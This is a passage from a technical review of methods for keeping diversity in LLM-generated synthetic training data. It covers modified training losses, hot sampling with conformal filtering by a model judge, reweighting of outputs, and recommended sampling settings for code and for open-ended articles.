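The methods so far leave the model as it is. Verine and colleagues change the training loss instead, so that the model gives more probability to the choices it would otherwise neglect. One of their losses multiplies the usual term for each correct token by a power of the probability q that the model currently gives it:

loss = −q^(1−α) · log q, with the first factor held fixed during each update

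At α = 1 this is ordinary training. At α = 1.4, a correct token with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 6.3, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 1.3. A short calculation shows where this leads. When training settles, the model's probabilities q_i must be proportional to p_i · q_i^(1−α), where p_i is the frequency in the data, which means that

q_i is proportional to p_i^(1/α)

With a perfect fit, the model learns the human data as if it had been sampled at temperature α. A token that never occurs in the data keeps zero probability, whereas raising the sampling temperature of a finished model also makes its mistakes more likely.

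Real models do not fit perfectly, and with this loss the precision of OLMo-1B's stories fell from 81.4 to 54.2 while recall rose from 8.9 to 11.9. A second loss ignores correct tokens whose probability is already above a limit, so training concentrates on the less likely ones. It raised recall to 12.6 and left precision almost unchanged at 81.3, though the MAUVE score fell from 0.104 to 0.096. On larger models, the second loss reduced precision much more as it raised recall. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama, precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9 and recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0.

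The programming results are weaker than they look. Verine and colleagues measure precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so recall can rise just because pass@1 falls. For OLMo-1B on simple Python problems, the second loss raised recall from 36.6 to 48.1 but cut precision from 42.0 to 6.4, so their sum, pass@100, fell from 78.6% to 54.5%. But for a Llama model trained on Alpaca, pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 50.4%.

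Changing the loss addresses the cause suggested by Wu and Farnia's measurements, which is that the model has learned too narrow a distribution. But it requires retraining the model that generates the data, which rules out most commercial models. Verine and colleagues also found that the new losses can be less stable than the ordinary one.

### Sampling hot, then filtering or reweighting

If a model sampled at high temperature writes both rare good text and nonsense, a filter can try to keep only the good text. Wu, Jeong and colleagues started with 853 symptom descriptions, each labelled with one of 22 diagnoses. GPT-4.1 nano extended each description with five new sentences at T = 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored all 4,265 sentences for quality, and the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 500 of them, from 100 descriptions.

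Wu and colleagues used the 500 double scores to decide how far to trust the cheap judge. For each of the 100 descriptions, they found the lowest cut-off on the cheap score that excluded every bad sentence. The simplest form of this technique, which is called conformal prediction, uses the 91st smallest of these cut-offs for new descriptions. If the new descriptions are like the old ones, that cut-off will exclude every bad sentence for at least 90% of them. Wu and colleagues refined this by adapting the cut-off to each new description, giving more weight to similar old descriptions.

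They trained a small classifier on the text that passed the filter and repeated the test with research abstracts and Twitter messages. The filtered data improved precision, recall and F1 by up to 3 percentage points compared with using no synthetic data. Unfiltered data helped with the diagnoses but not with the other two tasks. At T = 0.5, the added sentences had little effect on diagnosis, which suggests that the higher temperature helped when combined with filtering.

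The method requires extra samples and two rounds of scoring, and it can restore only text that the judge rates as good. If the judge scores an unusual but correct description as wrong, part of the tail will be removed again. Wu and colleagues found that a stricter quality threshold lowered the entropy of the surviving data, though not dramatically at mild settings.

Wu and Farnia propose a gentler version that keeps every sample. They sample several continuations for each prompt and reweight them, moving probability from overused answers to underused ones while staying close to the original output. In 1,000 completions of a sentence about a vibrant North American city, Vancouver's share fell from 19.8% to 13.7% and Miami's rose from 1.8% to 4.6%. The effective number of different answers rose from 13 to 17. A city that the model never mentioned in those completions still gets no weight.

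Reweighting did better than T = 1.9 on the quality measures, with 98% of its output in the range of real continuations and a loss of 3.71 under the independent model. But real continuations had a loss of 4.68, so the reweighted text was much more predictable than human text, and further from it on this measure than the T = 1.9 samples were. Its entropy may be closer to the right value, but it probably still lacks some of the surprising words that people use.

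### Choosing settings for answers that a program can check

Suppose a team wants training solutions for 2,000 programming problems that come with tests. The problems already make the prompts varied, so the remaining choices are about the solutions.

The team could begin at T = 1 and compare accuracy with and without truncation on a few hundred problems. The test is useful because the benefit of truncation depended on the model in La Rosa's measurements. If truncation doesn't improve accuracy, leaving it out should keep more approaches in the data, though this is an inference.

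Next, the team runs the tests and keeps the solutions that pass. The closest experimental evidence for this step comes from Lee and Liang, who found a gain from training only on self-checked solutions. Real tests should work at least as well, though Lee and Liang did not use any. Where there are no tests, Apple's recipe is a reasonable alternative, with settings tuned to the model.

Filtering for correct solutions will favour easy problems unless the team limits how many it keeps for each problem. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of 1,000 hard problems, which it solves 5% of the time, and 1,000 easy ones, which it solves 80% of the time. Keeping every correct solution gives about 1,000 solutions to hard problems and 16,000 to easy ones, so hard problems make up 6% of the data. Keeping at most one per problem gives about 640 and 1,000, which raises the hard problems' share to 39%.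 These figures are calculated from the assumed solve rates and don't measure any benefit from the limit. A limit of three or four clearly different solutions per problem would preserve more approaches, and extra attempts at the hard problems would solve some of the roughly 360 that had no correct solution.

### Choosing settings for open-ended text

Now suppose the team wants 10,000 short articles on local history, which no program can mark as right or wrong.

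Here the team should put most of its effort into the prompts. It could base each article on a different real document. Ma and Rajtmajer measured much more variety with this approach than with broad requests. N-gram scores can't show whether rare names from the documents appear in the articles, so the team should also search the articles for a sample of those names.

Srivastava's recursive runs give good reason to start with T = 1 and no truncation, though Drayson and colleagues' results with GPT-2 indicate that this setting does not suit every model. The team can check whether it suits theirs by generating a few hundred articles and comparing them with human ones, both by MAUVE and by reading. If the articles drift into nonsense, mild truncation is the better choice. The precision and recall results from the experiments with stories give little support for raising the temperature above 1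 to recover lost variety in this kind of text.

Filtering should then be light. Removing loops, broken text and near-copies is sensible, but no experiment described here shows how strict the filter can be before it damages open-ended text. A judge that scores style would probably give the most conventional articles the highest scores. The team could test this by sampling 20 articles from each of 50 prompts and measuring how much the articles for each prompt differ from one another before and after filtering. Mixing in real articles has better support than filtering does, from the recursive experiments, but the right proportion for a single round of training is still a guess.
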